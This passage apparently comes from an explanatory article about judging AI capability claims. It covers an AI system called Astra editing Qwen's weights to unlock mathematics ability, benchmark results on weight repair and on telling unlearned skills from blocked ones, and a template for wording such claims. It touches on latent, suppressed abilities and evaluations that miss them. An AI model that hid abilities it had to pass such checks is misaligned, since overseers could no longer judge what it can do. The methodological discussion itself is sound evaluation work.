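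The two definitions of capability lead to different conclusions about the original Qwen. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it could already solve many of these problems, because a small change brought the ability out. Harding and Sharadin's analysis, taken literally, suggests that Qwen could not, because it apparently tried and got stuck. Their analysis is more useful to someone who wants to use Qwen as released, while Shah and colleagues' definition is more useful to someone who wants to know what others might get it to do.

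Astra edited the weights with the help of a Python environment. In the experiment with these results, it could also run Qwen on practice problems for up to 50 rounds, so it could test its ideas and keep the changes that worked. Ahmed, who did not test editing, notes that a model may find a score-raising edit by searching, without understanding the network.

The final scores would be much less convincing if the practice problems came from the tests, as Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports. IT之家 reports that they came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, which are separate from the test questions. The iXBT article also mentions training problems, so Инк is probably mistaken. Readers can check because, according to Root.cz, a Czech technology site, the researchers published complete logs on GitHub for every experiment they presented, with the prompts, the code that Astra ran, the test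 results and the edited networks.

Those logs can't show whether the researchers ran other experiments they did not present. Инк reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours. To judge how reliable Astra is, readers would also need to know how many sessions failed.

Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, suggested in the Hindustan Times that Astra probably has this ability only because its training data described earlier experiments in which people edited networks. If so, weight editing is within the scope of its data, but Astra can still do it, just as a surgeon who learned from other surgeons can still operate. The success would be weaker evidence of this ability if Astra had recalled a published fix for this particular model.

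WeightBench guards against that kind of memory by rearranging each network's internal numbers without changing what the network does. It also strictly limits how often a model can run the network it is editing. Marasini and colleagues did not report results for Astra, but their benchmark includes four tasks about reasoning loops, which they tried on four models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored above zero on three of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, while the other two models never scored above zero. Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404 across all the repair tasks and 0.829 on writing networks from scratch. Astra is therefore not the only model with some of this ability, but repairs are still unreliable under stricter conditions.

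In another group of tasks, models had to determine whether a network had never learned a skill or had learned it but was blocked from using it, as with Qwen's mathematics. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.260. Models can't yet be trusted to judge from the weights alone whether another model's failure is a real limit.

A model's measured success rate depends on which attempts the testers count. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tests a method in which an editing model receives sixteen solved examples of a task and changes a model's weights, with the aim that the edited model can do the task without any examples in its prompt. The paper compares this method with prompting and ordinary training on six tasks, and reports that it matches fine-tuning. But in one version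 of the test, one of the editing models did worse than fine-tuning once the researchers counted the runs it had not finished.

### How to word a claim

A sound claim says which model was tested and when, what tools it had, how much effort went into the prompt or tuning, and how often it succeeded. It should also say whether the answers could have been in the training data. A general form would be:

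"In [month and year], [model] succeeded at [task] in [number] of [number] attempts, using [harness and tools] after [prompting or tuning]. The test items [were / were not] public before the model's training ended."

For the original Qwen, one could write: "In November 2026, researchers reported that Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 7.9% on MATH-500 without tuning, with 93% of its answers reaching a limit of 32,768 tokens." This doesn't imply that Qwen cannot do mathematics, so the later score of 48.1% doesn't contradict it. The claim about Astra should mention Python, the 50 rounds of trial runs and the failure to improve Gemma much.

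The same form works for failures, as long as the claim lists the prompts and tools the testers tried. Bender and Koller could have written in 2020 that GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly in five attempts, with no solved examples in the prompt. That statement would still be true today, unlike their broader claim about every model trained only to predict text.
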